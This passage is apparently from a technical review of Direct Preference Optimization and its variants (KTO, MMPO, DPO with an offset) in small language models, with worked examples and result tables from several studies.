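| Option | Before | After pushing down S | After pushing down P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (the favourite) | 60% | 80% | 33% |
| Q (the chosen response) | 20% | 12% | 36% |
| R | 15% | 8% | 25% |
| S | 5% | 0.3% | 7% |

Pushing down the probability of response S frees less than 5 percentage points, yet response P gains 20, mostly from Q and R. Pushing down P instead raises the probability of all the others. These examples cover only half of a DPO update, which also pushes up the preferred response, here Q. If the responses were single words with independent scores, this upward push would more than make up for Q's loss. In longer responses, the preferred and rejected texts diverge after a few tokens, so the two pushes act in different contexts and may not offset each other.

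Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability of several kinds of response, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected responses. None of these became more likely during DPO. They also took the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response, and the average log probability of the resulting sequence rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes over the data. These tokens don't necessarily belong to a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

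Their remedy is to include the rejected responses in supervised fine-tuning, so that these responses are no longer unlikely when DPO starts. This made the model slightly worse at first, with a win rate of 47 per cent against the ordinary procedure. After four passes of DPO, it won 69 per cent of comparisons according to ChatGPT and 60 per cent according to Claude.

These experiments show that squeezing happens in models below 3 billion parameters. Their main analysis does not compare its severity across model sizes, and the softmax argument applies to models of any size.

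Squeezing also seems to conflict with Cai and colleagues' finding that less likely rejected programs work better. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, likewise attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already avoids. One possible explanation for the conflict is that squeezing strengthens whatever the model already favours. Cai and colleagues had first trained their students on correct programs, so the responses those models favoured may often have been good. A small model that favours weaker responses might not benefit in the same way.

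### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

Later work mostly tries to limit how far DPO pushes response probabilities down. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to errors that grow fastest in directions where the loss curves steeply. It proposes using an existing training method that favours flatter regions. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes the objective, replacing the KL divergence with alternatives designed to resist displacement.

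Keeping the chosen response's probability high does not prevent every kind of damage. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studies a version of DPO with an SFT term that largely stops this probability from falling, and still finds worse performance on tasks outside the training target. It does not test whether displacement would have appeared without the SFT term.

Removing DPO's downward push on rejected responses altogether could also be a mistake. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates this push from the upward push on preferred responses and finds that, late in training, the downward push influences behaviour outside the training distribution. It suggests that this may help DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning.

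### A falling loss can leave rankings wrong

DPO can also fail to make the chosen response more likely than the rejected one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measure this with ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which the model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. This differs from checking the sign of the implicit margin, which uses each response's probability relative to its probability under the reference model.

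On one standard dataset, four preference-trained models with about 7 billion parameters (Llama 2 Chat, Tulu 2 DPO, Zephyr DPO and Gemma IT) had ranking accuracies of 40 to 42 per cent, or 53 to 54 per cent when log probabilities were divided by response length. Longer responses usually have lower probabilities, but people often prefer them. Some of the rankings counted as wrong therefore reflect length rather than a failure to distinguish quality.

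Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO to see how their rankings of responses change. When Pythia-2.8B reached its lowest validation loss, it had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the training pairs it originally ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in loss came from widening the margins of pairs it already ranked correctly.

The reason is that DPO starts every pair at the same loss, however badly the reference model ranks it. Let c be the log probability of the rejected response minus that of the chosen one under the reference model. The ranking becomes correct only when the loss reaches −log σ(βc) or less. With β = 0.1, the thresholds are:

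| How far the reference favours the rejected response (c) | Loss needed to correct the ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.598 |
| 10 | 0.313 |
| 20 | 0.127 |
| 50 | 0.007 |

Suppose the reference model assigns log probabilities of −60 to the chosen response and −40 to the rejected one. If training moves them to −58 and −46, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.371, but the rejected response's log probability is still higher by 12.

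Part of the shortfall in ranking accuracy is intended, because DPO is designed to keep the model near its reference. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer a response and β is 0.1, the ideal solution multiplies the ratio of its probability to that of the rejected response by (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58. A pair stays wrongly ranked if the reference favours the rejected response by more than this factor. But Chen and colleagues calculated that the ideal solutions would have median ranking accuracies of 73 to 99 per cent, so the penalty for leaving the reference explains only a small part of the shortfall.

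They found the problem in models of different sizes, but the models came from different families, so the comparison does not show that the problem is worse in smaller models. If a weaker reference model ranked pairs less accurately, training would start with more errors, and the thresholds would make the larger ones hard to correct.

A model can improve at ranking responses without writing better ones. In Pythia-2.8B, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training. Later the win rate fell, even though ranking accuracy and test loss were still improving.

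### Clear distinctions come first

DPO also learns some preferences faster than others. In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, Im and Li (2024) trained Llama-2-7B to say whether it would make statements associated with a personality trait or belief. The correct answer was "Yes" for 500 statements and "No" for another 500. They define preference distinguishability as the distance between the model's average internal representations of these two groups. This measure compares the model's representations of different prompts, whereas the CHES score compares two responses to one prompt.

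The loss fell faster for more distinguishable traits. When Im and Li trained two traits together, the one with the higher "priority level" improved faster. This level depends on the length and direction of a trait's difference vector, which is the average representation of its "Yes" statements minus that of its "No" statements. The first DPO update follows the mean of the traits' difference vectors, and each trait benefits in proportion to the dot product of its own vector with that mean.

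If two traits have vectors (4, 0) and (0, 1), the mean is (2, 0.5). The dot products of the two vectors with the mean are 8 and 0.5, so the first trait initially gains 16 times as much as the second. If the second vector is (−1, 1) instead, the mean is (1.5, 0.5) and the second dot product is −1, so the first update makes the second trait worse.

This supports the earlier suggestion that DPO may favour improvements that are easy to learn over those that matter most. For example, it could favour an obvious difference in tone over a subtle safety distinction. The theory covers only final-layer training, as in the experiments above, and testing one 7-billion-parameter model does not show how the effect changes with size. If smaller models separate subtle distinctions less clearly, they would learn them even later, but this is an inference.

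### Overoptimisation is worse in the smallest model

Overoptimisation occurs when further training improves the measured objective but makes responses worse. It is the only effect here with direct evidence that it worsens in smaller models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. They used about 92,000 pairs, seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops widening the margin once it is large enough. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

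A small β gives the model a large KL budget, so it can move far from the reference model. As the distance grew, win rates rose and then fell. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further than the larger models at the same settings, won less often and began to deteriorate almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimisation and showed little or none with IPO. With large budgets, the best result often came within the first quarter of one pass over the data.

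The curves fit a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, developed for RLHF:

quality = d(a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference, and a and b are fitted constants. Quality peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). A quadratic in d fitted the DPO results about as well, so the fit supports the finding that quality rises and then falls as d grows, but doesn't show that this formula is right.

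This is a better test of size than the studies of displacement because it uses one model family and the same data. However, every size had the same learning rate, so settings tuned for the smallest model might narrow the gap. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, so the margin of error is about 6 percentage points near 50 per cent. The smallest model's low win rate could also partly reflect a weaker starting point, although that would not explain why it moved so far from the reference model or declined so early.

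Rafailov and colleagues also found that length explained more of the variation in implicit rewards for smaller models, especially the one with 1 billion parameters. Tight KL budgets had a similar effect at every model size. They hypothesise that a model relies on simple features such as length when it has little capacity or little freedom to move away from the reference model. This behaviour resembles that of the misspecified model that learned to favour long answers, but a correlation with length does not establish that misspecification is the cause.

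Their results also suggest that a falling probability for the chosen response is not a reason to stop training. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, so those responses resemble its typical output. As the model being trained moves away from the reference, the chosen responses then tend to become less likely on average, even when the model improves. In the experiments, win rates rose as the probability of the chosen responses began to fall, and declined only after that probability had fallen further.

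Among models of the same size, the DPO loss did not predict the win rate either, nor did the share of pairs with a positive implicit margin. A developer training a 1-billion-parameter model should therefore save several checkpoints during the first pass and choose between them by comparing the responses they generate.

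## Measured gains and losses from DPO in small models

An early comparison across model sizes found that preference training could make small models worse at other tasks. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained seven models at Anthropic, ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They used RLHF with PPO, since DPO did not yet exist.

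### The alignment tax

Bai and colleagues tested each model before and after training on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and text completion. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained only the question, and held steady when it also contained solved examples. The smaller models got worse on a wide range of tests, a loss known as an alignment tax. Models first trained on Python code showed the same pattern on programming problems, although this comparison omits the 3-billion-parameter model because its training was unstable.

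Human ratings, based on comparisons of answers, improved even for models more than fifty times smaller than the largest (about 1 billion parameters or fewer). These models lost some of their ability on benchmarks, but this tax does not mean that they failed to learn the preferences.

Limited capacity could explain the loss, but part of it could also come from unsuitable comparison data. Almost all the responses that people compared came from models with 52 billion parameters. The reward model was therefore trained on little text like a small model's, and may have scored such text less accurately. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that it made training less stable for the smaller models.

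A separate experiment on reward models gives better evidence about capacity, because a reward model only has to judge responses. Bai and colleagues trained reward models of every size on the same comparisons, some about helpfulness and some about harmlessness. The two goals conflict, and a model trained on only one kind of comparison ranked the other kind much worse than chance. When they made harmlessness errors count ten times as much in the loss, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent in the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5 per cent in the 52-billion-parameter one. This supports the earlier inference that trade-offs between improvements are harsher in small models, at least when the models score responses. It does not show how steep the trade-off is at 1 billion parameters, or whether it is the same in models that write responses.

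The size of the reward model also mattered. Small policies trained against a reward model of their own size eventually scored poorly on the largest reward model, which is consistent with Shi and colleagues' argument for pairing a small policy with a larger reward model.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, found that the benefits of modest alignment interventions grow with model size. Learning from ranked responses worked much better than imitation and often improved faster with size, whereas learning only to distinguish good from bad did about as well as imitation. A later method that labels each response only as acceptable or not did better than these results would suggest, though not clearly in small models.

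### SFT and preference training at the same sizes

The tax is what a model loses on other tasks. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured what preference training adds to SFT. They trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion on the same mixture of three public preference datasets, with the same settings except those specific to a method. GPT-4 compared each model's answers to test prompts with the responses that SFT would have used as targets.

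Preference training gave "virtually no gains over SFT alone" in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Only the 13- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models matched the target responses, and only with some of the methods, including DPO.

The quality of the starting model must matter as well as its size, because Pythia-12B is nearly as large as Llama-13B yet did not match the targets. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that better base models, or SFT data less similar to the preference data, would probably have left more room for a gain. Their SFT examples were a subset of the chosen responses, so the models had already learned to imitate many of the answers that DPO later trained them to prefer.

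The result also looks less favourable than the one in the original DPO paper, where Pythia-2.8B beat the preferred responses in its dataset, but the two studies used different targets. The original test used only Anthropic's dialogues, in which language models wrote both responses. People wrote many of the targets in the KTO study, and these may be harder for a small model to beat.

Ethayarajh and colleagues got surprisingly good results from rewards that carried little information. They gave a simplified version of PPO a reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one, with no learned reward model, and it did as well as DPO for every model except Llama-30B. But below about 7 billion parameters neither method improved much on SFT, so their similar results there are weak evidence about which signal is better for small models.

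### KTO: learning from one response at a time

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), the method that Ethayarajh and colleagues propose, needs no pairs. Each example is a prompt, one response and a binary label that says whether the response is acceptable. The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. With r̂ as the implicit reward from DPO, the losses are

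acceptable response: λ_D · (1 − σ(r̂ − βz₀))

unacceptable response: λ_U · (1 − σ(βz₀ − r̂))

The reference point z₀ estimates the KL divergence between the model and the reference model. To compute it efficiently, KTO pairs each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt, averages log(π/π_ref) over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. If the model makes everything in the batch more likely, z₀ rises too and the loss does not improve.

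The weights λ_D and λ_U are normally 1, but changing them can correct for an imbalance in the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a λ_D between 10 and 15 when there is one acceptable response for every ten unacceptable ones.

The Moon example shows how KTO differs from DPO. The next table uses the earlier log probabilities, with β = 0.1, z₀ = 0 and both weights equal to 1.

| Updates | KTO loss for A (acceptable) | KTO loss for B (unacceptable) | KTO total | DPO loss |
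|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.693 |
| A rises by 2, B falls by 8 | 0.450 | 0.310 | 0.760 | 0.313 |
| A falls by 6, B falls by 16 | 0.646 | 0.168 | 0.814 | 0.313 |

DPO treats the last two cases alike. KTO gives a lower loss when A becomes more likely, but its total loss still falls if both responses become less likely, so KTO does not rule out likelihood displacement.

KTO also gives difficult examples less weight than DPO does. The size of its update is proportional to s(1 − s), where s = σ(r̂ − βz₀). This factor is largest when the implicit reward equals the reference point and shrinks towards zero on both sides. If an acceptable response has an implicit reward 3 below the reference point, the factor is 0.045, less than a fifth of its maximum. DPO would give a pair with an implicit margin of −3 a weight of 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. KTO therefore largely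 ignores examples that the model gets badly wrong, which helps if they are mislabelled or beyond the model's ability. However, it may also ignore difficult examples that are needed for training. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes over the data to reduce this risk.

Some evidence at 7 billion parameters favours KTO over DPO. A Mistral-based model scored 39.0 per cent on GSM8K before preference training, 40.0 after DPO on UltraFeedback and 53.5 after KTO on the same data. Replacing KTO's flattening curve with DPO's logarithmic one lowered the KTO score to 42.5.

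Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one acceptable and one unacceptable response and trained the same Pythia and Llama models without SFT. KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the two methods did not differ significantly on any Pythia model. They suggest that a model needs a minimum capacity before the difference appears. Their results make this doubtful if capacity means parameter count, because KTO had a significant advantage on Llama-7B but not on the larger Pythia-12B. Pythia's weaker pretraining could explain the pattern just as well.

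### A medical model with 0.1 billion parameters

More recent work isolates the DPO stage in much smaller models. In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a medical model with 100 million parameters from scratch. They pretrained it on general text and then medical text, fine-tuned a separate copy for each of three question-answering benchmarks, and applied DPO to each copy. Each preference pair contained the correct answer and one of the wrong ones.

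MedMCQA contains questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and MedQA contains clinical cases in the style of the American licensing exam. Each PubMedQA question comes with a research abstract that can answer it. The fourth test, the medical part of MMLU, has no training set, so the model trained on MedMCQA was tested on it. Random guessing would score 25 per cent on every test except PubMedQA, where the options are yes, no and maybe. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the paper's standard deviation for the DPO model over three seeds.

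| Benchmark | Test questions | SFT | SFT then DPO | Standard deviation | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, medical | 1,862 | 29.7 | 32.4 | 1.0 | about 50 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 57.9 | 58.2 | 1.8 | 1 or 2 |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 33.9 | 34.9 | 0.6 | about 42 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 26.6 | 28.1 | 1.0 | about 19 |

The average rose from 37.0 to 38.4 per cent. The paper's tables show a gain of 2.7 points on MMLU, although one passage describes a slight decline. The significance tests compare MedLLM with other models rather than comparing its DPO and SFT versions, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. The MMLU gain may partly be a recovery from a loss during medical pretraining, since a version without that pretraining had scored 31.1 after SFT alone.

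The average difference in log probability between correct and incorrect answers grew 5.2-fold, from 0.1037 to 0.5403. Rahman and colleagues conclude that DPO sharpens distinctions the model can already make but does not supply missing knowledge.

A model can become more confident without getting more answers right. Suppose it gives four options probabilities of 28, 30, 22 and 20 per cent, and the first is correct. The correct option's log probability exceeds those of the others by an average of 0.17. If training triples every difference in log probability, this average grows to 0.51 and the probabilities become about 32, 40, 16 and 12 per cent, but the model still chooses the second option.

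But the growth in the margin is smaller than it sounds, because the margin started close to zero. A log-probability gap of 0.1037 makes the correct answer about 1.1 times as likely as a wrong one, and a gap of 0.5403 makes it about 1.7 times as likely. With β = 0.1, a pair whose gap grew this much would have an implicit margin of only 0.044 and a DPO loss of 0.672, compared with 0.693 at the start. The validation loss on MedMCQA was 0.661 at the best checkpoint, which confirms that DPO only slightly changed how the model treated new questions. The model may have had no more knowledge to sharpen, or the training may have been too short or generalised poorly.

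The design makes it hard to tell whether capacity was the obstacle. DPO reused the questions from SFT, which had already supplied the correct option and so implied that the others were wrong. The pairs therefore contained no new facts for a model of any size to learn. Rahman and colleagues also did not compare DPO with a longer SFT run. On MedMCQA, 8,000 steps of 32 questions cover the training set only 1.4 times, so another 2,000 steps of SFT might have produced as large a gain as DPO did.

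An earlier stage supports their reading better. During medical pretraining, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) halved from 27.3 to 13.6, while its average accuracy on three of the benchmarks stayed at about 30 per cent. The model learned the style of medical writing without learning many usable facts. Testing the reading with DPO would require preference pairs about facts absent from the SFT data, in models of several sizes. A simpler check could use the existing model. A net gain of 42 correct answers could include hundreds of changes in both directions, but if DPO only sharpens what the model has already learned, the model should answer nearly the same questions correctly before and after.

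### GPT-2 on paraphrases and sonnets

Feng and Yang, in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, compared the SFT and DPO stages more fully on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. In the first task, the model had to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. They trained it on 283,011 examples and measured accuracy on 40,430 development examples. For DPO, the chosen response was the correct label and the rejected response was the other label.

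| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| 3 passes of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| 9 passes of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |
| LoRA: SFT only | 87.70% |
| LoRA: SFT, then DPO | 88.48% |

DPO raised accuracy by 0.18 points with full fine-tuning and by 0.78 points with LoRA. Switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning raised it more, by 1.6 to 2.2 points. The largest of the three gains came from increasing the number of SFT examples from 28,300 to 283,000, which raised accuracy from 83.9 to 88.7 per cent.

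The gain of 0.18 is too small to trust. Feng and Yang ran each setting once and chose the best pass using the same examples they reported accuracy on. While tuning the learning rate and β, they had also run DPO on the same nine-pass SFT model with the settings they later adopted. That run reached only 89.75 per cent, below the SFT model. It may have been shorter, but the two DPO runs differ by more than the reported gain.

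It is more surprising that DPO worked without SFT. When Ethayarajh and colleagues skipped SFT, their DPO models tended to ramble and invent entire conversations. Feng and Yang point out that their preference labels closely resemble the supervised ones. The formula they print shows how close the resemblance is, because it leaves out the reference model:

loss = −log σ( β · (log P(y_w|x) − log P(y_l|x)) )

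When there are only two possible labels, let s be the log probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. The SFT loss, −log P(correct), then equals −log σ(s), and the DPO loss as printed is −log σ(βs), so the two would be identical if β were 1.

With Feng and Yang's β of 0.2, the printed DPO loss differs from the SFT loss only in how it weights the examples. SFT gives an example with s = −3, which the model gets wrong, about 20 times the weight of one with s = 3, which it gets right. With the printed DPO loss, the ratio is only 1.8. If the code matches the formula, this experiment compares two ways of training a classifier and provides little evidence about learning preferences between written answers.

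The second task was closer to ordinary preference training. GPT-2 generated the last eleven lines of a Shakespeare sonnet from the first three. Each preference pair had the original lines as the chosen response and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. The chrF score measures how much the generated lines overlap with the original in short character sequences, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Preference pairs | Number of pairs | SFT score | Score after DPO |
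|---|---|---|---|
| From the sonnets used in SFT | 97 | 41.75 | 41.94 |
| From sonnets held back from SFT | 65 | 41.46 | 41.74 |
| Same held-back sonnets, five rejected versions each | 325 | 41.46 | 41.46 |

For comparison, the SFT model's score had a standard deviation of 0.28 when Feng and Yang repeated the sampling with 20 random seeds. The gain of 0.28 from held-back sonnets looks the most promising, since those sonnets were new to the model. However, holding them back had weakened the SFT model. Training on half the sonnets with SFT and the other half with DPO gave a score of 41.74, almost exactly the score for SFT on all of them.

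Adding more rejected versions of the same sonnets did not improve the score, which was highest before DPO began. New prompts would have helped more. However, the development set had only 12 sonnets and the score was based on character overlap, so these results are weak evidence about the quality of the poems.

### Small models that have already had instruction training

Both MedLLM and GPT-2 began without any general training as assistants. Developers more often start from a released chat model, and the most useful measurement is then the model's score immediately before and after the preference stage. Ethayarajh and colleagues report scores for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training it with KTO on UltraFeedback, but not before. Readers can still compare training with and without an additional round of SFT. The table includes Llama-3-8B as a larger model for comparison. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection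 of reasoning tasks.

| Model | Training | β | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | SFT, then KTO | 0.10 | 13.01 | 32.39 | 61.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | KTO only | 0.50 | 16.63 | 20.41 | 60.35 |
| Llama-3-8B | SFT, then KTO | 0.05 | 10.59 | 65.15 | 60.20 |
| Llama-3-8B | KTO only | 0.10 | 11.25 | 65.26 | 57.92 |

The version of the 3-billion-parameter model that judges preferred scored 12 points lower on reasoning, while the larger model's reasoning score barely changed. This resembles an alignment tax, but without the original scores we cannot tell whether KTO lowered the score or the extra SFT raised it. The values of β also differ, and the Llama model started from pretraining alone.

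Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT is a proper before-and-after comparison of safety. Refusals dropped after DPO, but selecting different preference pairs reversed the drop, so the loss came from the data and not from the model being unable to refuse.

### Comparing the results

The table lists these measurements alongside Gopalan and colleagues' results for two small models trained on UltraFeedback. Changes are in percentage points unless marked otherwise.

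| Study | Model size | Training data | Label | Baseline | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 13M to 52B | Helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues | Better of two, through a reward model | Same model before RLHF | Benchmarks fall in small models; some rise at 13B and 52B |
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | 1.4B to 30B | Three public preference datasets | Better of two | SFT alone | Almost none up to 7B |
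| Ethayarajh and colleagues | 3B | UltraFeedback | Acceptable or not | Not given | Unknown |
| Rahman and colleagues | 0.1B | Medical questions | Correct or wrong answer | SFT on the same questions | +1.4 on average |
| Feng and Yang | 124M | Quora questions | Correct or wrong class | SFT on the same questions | +0.18; +0.78 with LoRA |
| Feng and Yang | 124M | Sonnets | Original or generated | SFT on all or half the sonnets | 0 to +0.28 chrF |
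| Razin and colleagues | 2B | Unsafe prompts | Better of two | Released chat model | −25.7 in refusals |
| Gopalan and colleagues | 0.6B and 1B | UltraFeedback | Better of two | Original model | MMLU-Pro: +11.3% and +6.3%; RewardBench 2: −8.2% and +14.1% (relative) |

Bai and colleagues, Ethayarajh and colleagues, and the earlier study of overoptimisation in Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters kept the data and the main recipe the same across a range of model sizes. The other rows cover a single size or models from different families, so they show what happened to particular small models but not whether a larger one would have gained more.

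Even a fixed recipe can suit one model size better than another. Bai and colleagues' responses came from their largest model. Ethayarajh and colleagues used the same default learning rate for every size, although they advise a lower rate for smaller models.

The choice of baseline probably explains part of the pattern. The gains are smallest where SFT had already used the same correct or chosen answers, so DPO added only the contrast with worse ones. Gopalan and colleagues measured their larger gains on MMLU-Pro against models without this extra SFT. A fairer test of capacity would be to train models of several sizes on the same SFT data, then compare DPO on new prompts with continued SFT on the chosen responses to those prompts. If DPO beat continued SFT only in the larger models, limited capacity would be a more convincing explanation than repeated data.

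## Training on how much better one response is

Almost all of these small models learned from binary labels, so their results leave open whether labels that also recorded the quality gap would have taught them more. A developer who has ratings can put the gap into the DPO loss in three ways. With M for the implicit margin, the loss for one pair becomes one of these:

soft target: −p log σ(M) − (1 − p) log σ(−M)

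required margin: −log σ(M − Δ)

weight: −w log σ(M)

Here p is the probability that the chosen response is better, Δ is an offset and w is a weight. All three grow with the quality gap. Setting p = 1, Δ = 0 or w = 1 gives ordinary DPO.

### How the three losses differ

Only the soft target has a finite best margin. The slope of its loss with respect to the margin M is σ(M) − p, which is zero when M = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logit of p. The loss is therefore lowest at a margin of about 2.94 for a label of 0.95, and about 0.85 for a label of 0.70. If the margin grows past that point, the loss rises and training reduces the margin again. With a binary label (p = 1), the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

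The loss keeps falling after M passes the required margin Δ. When M equals Δ, the loss is still 0.693, the value at which ordinary DPO starts. The offset makes training push harder on pairs with wide gaps, but neither an offset nor a weight sets a value of M at which training stops pushing.

The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin up, measured by its negative slope, for a clear preference (p = 0.95) and a slight one (p = 0.70). The offsets are the logits of these probabilities, and the weights are 2p − 1.

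| Loss | Clear, M = 0 | Clear, M = 3 | Slight, M = 0 | Slight, M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Soft target | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| Required margin | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Weight | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

At the start of training, the soft target and this weight have the same effect. Their effects diverge as the margin grows, until the soft target reverses the direction of the update on the slight preference. This reversal comes later when β is smaller. To reach a margin of 2.94, the log probability of the chosen response must rise by 29 relative to the rejected one if β is 0.1, and by 294 if β is 0.01. If training ends well before the reversal, soft labels work mainly as weights. Soft labels also do not correct misspecification, because the loss still favours the pairs that appear most often.

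### Margin Matching Preference Optimization

*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) turns ratings into soft labels. The method, MMPO, takes the difference m between the two responses' ratings and sets the label to p = σ(γm), where γ is a scaling constant. The best implicit margin is the logit of p, which is γm, so it is proportional to the rating gap. With γ = 1.1, ratings of 8 and 7 give a label of 0.75 and a best margin of 1.1, while ratings of 8 and 4 give 0.99 and 4.4.

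They trained two Gemma models and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. They also trained the Gemma models on Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which scores Reddit replies by net positive votes. The table gives results on MT-bench, where GPT-4 rates answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10.

| Model | Feedback | SFT | DPO | MMPO | MMPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 | 0.01 |
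| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3-8B | UltraFeedback | – | 7.41 | 7.58 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2B | SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-7B | SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 | 0.74 |

The smallest model gained least from soft labels on both datasets, and on UltraFeedback it gained almost nothing. Soft labels helped more with Reddit votes, where ordinary DPO made the 7-billion-parameter model worse than SFT. Kim and colleagues suggest that human votes are noisy, so DPO may strongly favour a reply that is only slightly better, or even slightly worse.

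Ranking accuracy on RewardBench gives a different order. After training on UltraFeedback, MMPO's advantage over DPO was 2.9 points for Gemma-2B (62.3 against 59.4 per cent), 2.6 for Gemma-7B and 0.9 for Llama-3-8B. Gemma-2B therefore became better at ranking answers, although the answers it wrote were not noticeably better. It improved most on reasoning, from 49.6 to 59.8 per cent.

Neither result isolates the effect of model size, because Kim and colleagues used a learning rate twenty times higher for the 2-billion-parameter model and tuned γ separately for each size. They also selected the checkpoints with the highest MT-bench scores, so those scores are higher than the models would get on new questions.

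MMPO's labels are softer than DPO's and also vary with the quality gap. To separate these effects, Kim and colleagues tested conservative DPO, which gives every pair the same soft label. Softer labels alone did not help. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback scored 7.12 on MT-bench with labels of either 0.9 or 0.8, compared with 7.40 with binary labels.

Dropping close pairs did not help on UltraFeedback either, although it could on the noisier Reddit votes. Removing the 65 per cent of pairs with gaps of 2 or less lowered the score to 7.07. Removing only the exact ties, 6 per cent of pairs, lowered it more, to 6.93. It is hard to see why ties alone would matter so much. If the drop reflects variation between runs, MMPO's gain of 0.13 on the same data could too.

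### Calibration and overfitting

A model is well calibrated if its predicted preferences match how often people prefer each response. Kim and colleagues tested this on existing human preference datasets. After DPO, Gemma-7B was overconfident at some probabilities and underconfident at others. MMPO gave a much lower expected calibration error, which measures the average difference between predicted and observed frequencies.

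One example in the MMPO paper compares two replies to a question about the Terminator films, with 142 and 140 votes. The model trained with DPO gave the more popular reply a 96 per cent chance of being preferred, while the model trained with MMPO gave it 69 per cent. With γ = 0.3, the value used for the larger Gemma model, the label for a two-vote gap is 65 per cent.

During a third pass over UltraFeedback, the DPO model's margins on validation pairs rose sharply while its MT-bench score fell. The MMPO model's margins stayed moderate and its score rose, as expected from a loss that is minimised at a finite margin. Both tests used the 7-billion-parameter model, so they do not show whether soft labels would prevent a similar drop in score in a smaller one.

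Reward models provide some evidence at 2 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues generated up to 256 answers per question and had a reward model select the best. With ordinary reward models, the quality of the selected answers peaked at 64 samples and then fell slightly at the smaller size, whereas quality kept improving with reward models trained on soft labels.

### Required margins and comparisons between pairs

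Meta trained reward models for Llama 2 with required margins that depended on a four-level human rating of how much better the preferred response was. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) applies the idea to DPO, using an offset that depends on the difference between the responses' rewards. For summarisation, Amini and colleagues derived the offset from human scores on a Likert scale, which has fixed levels. They report significantly better results than DPO, especially with few preference pairs. Their released summarisation example uses their version of the training code with GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

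Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, compare several uses of the gap on Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their own method replaces ratings with comparisons between pairs. An annotator looks at two preference pairs and says which one shows the bigger improvement. The current margin of the weaker pair then becomes the offset for the stronger one:

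loss = −log σ( M_strong − M_weak )

For example, an annotator might judge that correcting an error about the Moon's rotation is a bigger improvement than removing an unneeded greeting. If the model's margin on the greeting pair is 0.8, the Moon pair gets an offset of 0.8. The calculation treats M_weak as a fixed number between 0 and 10, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

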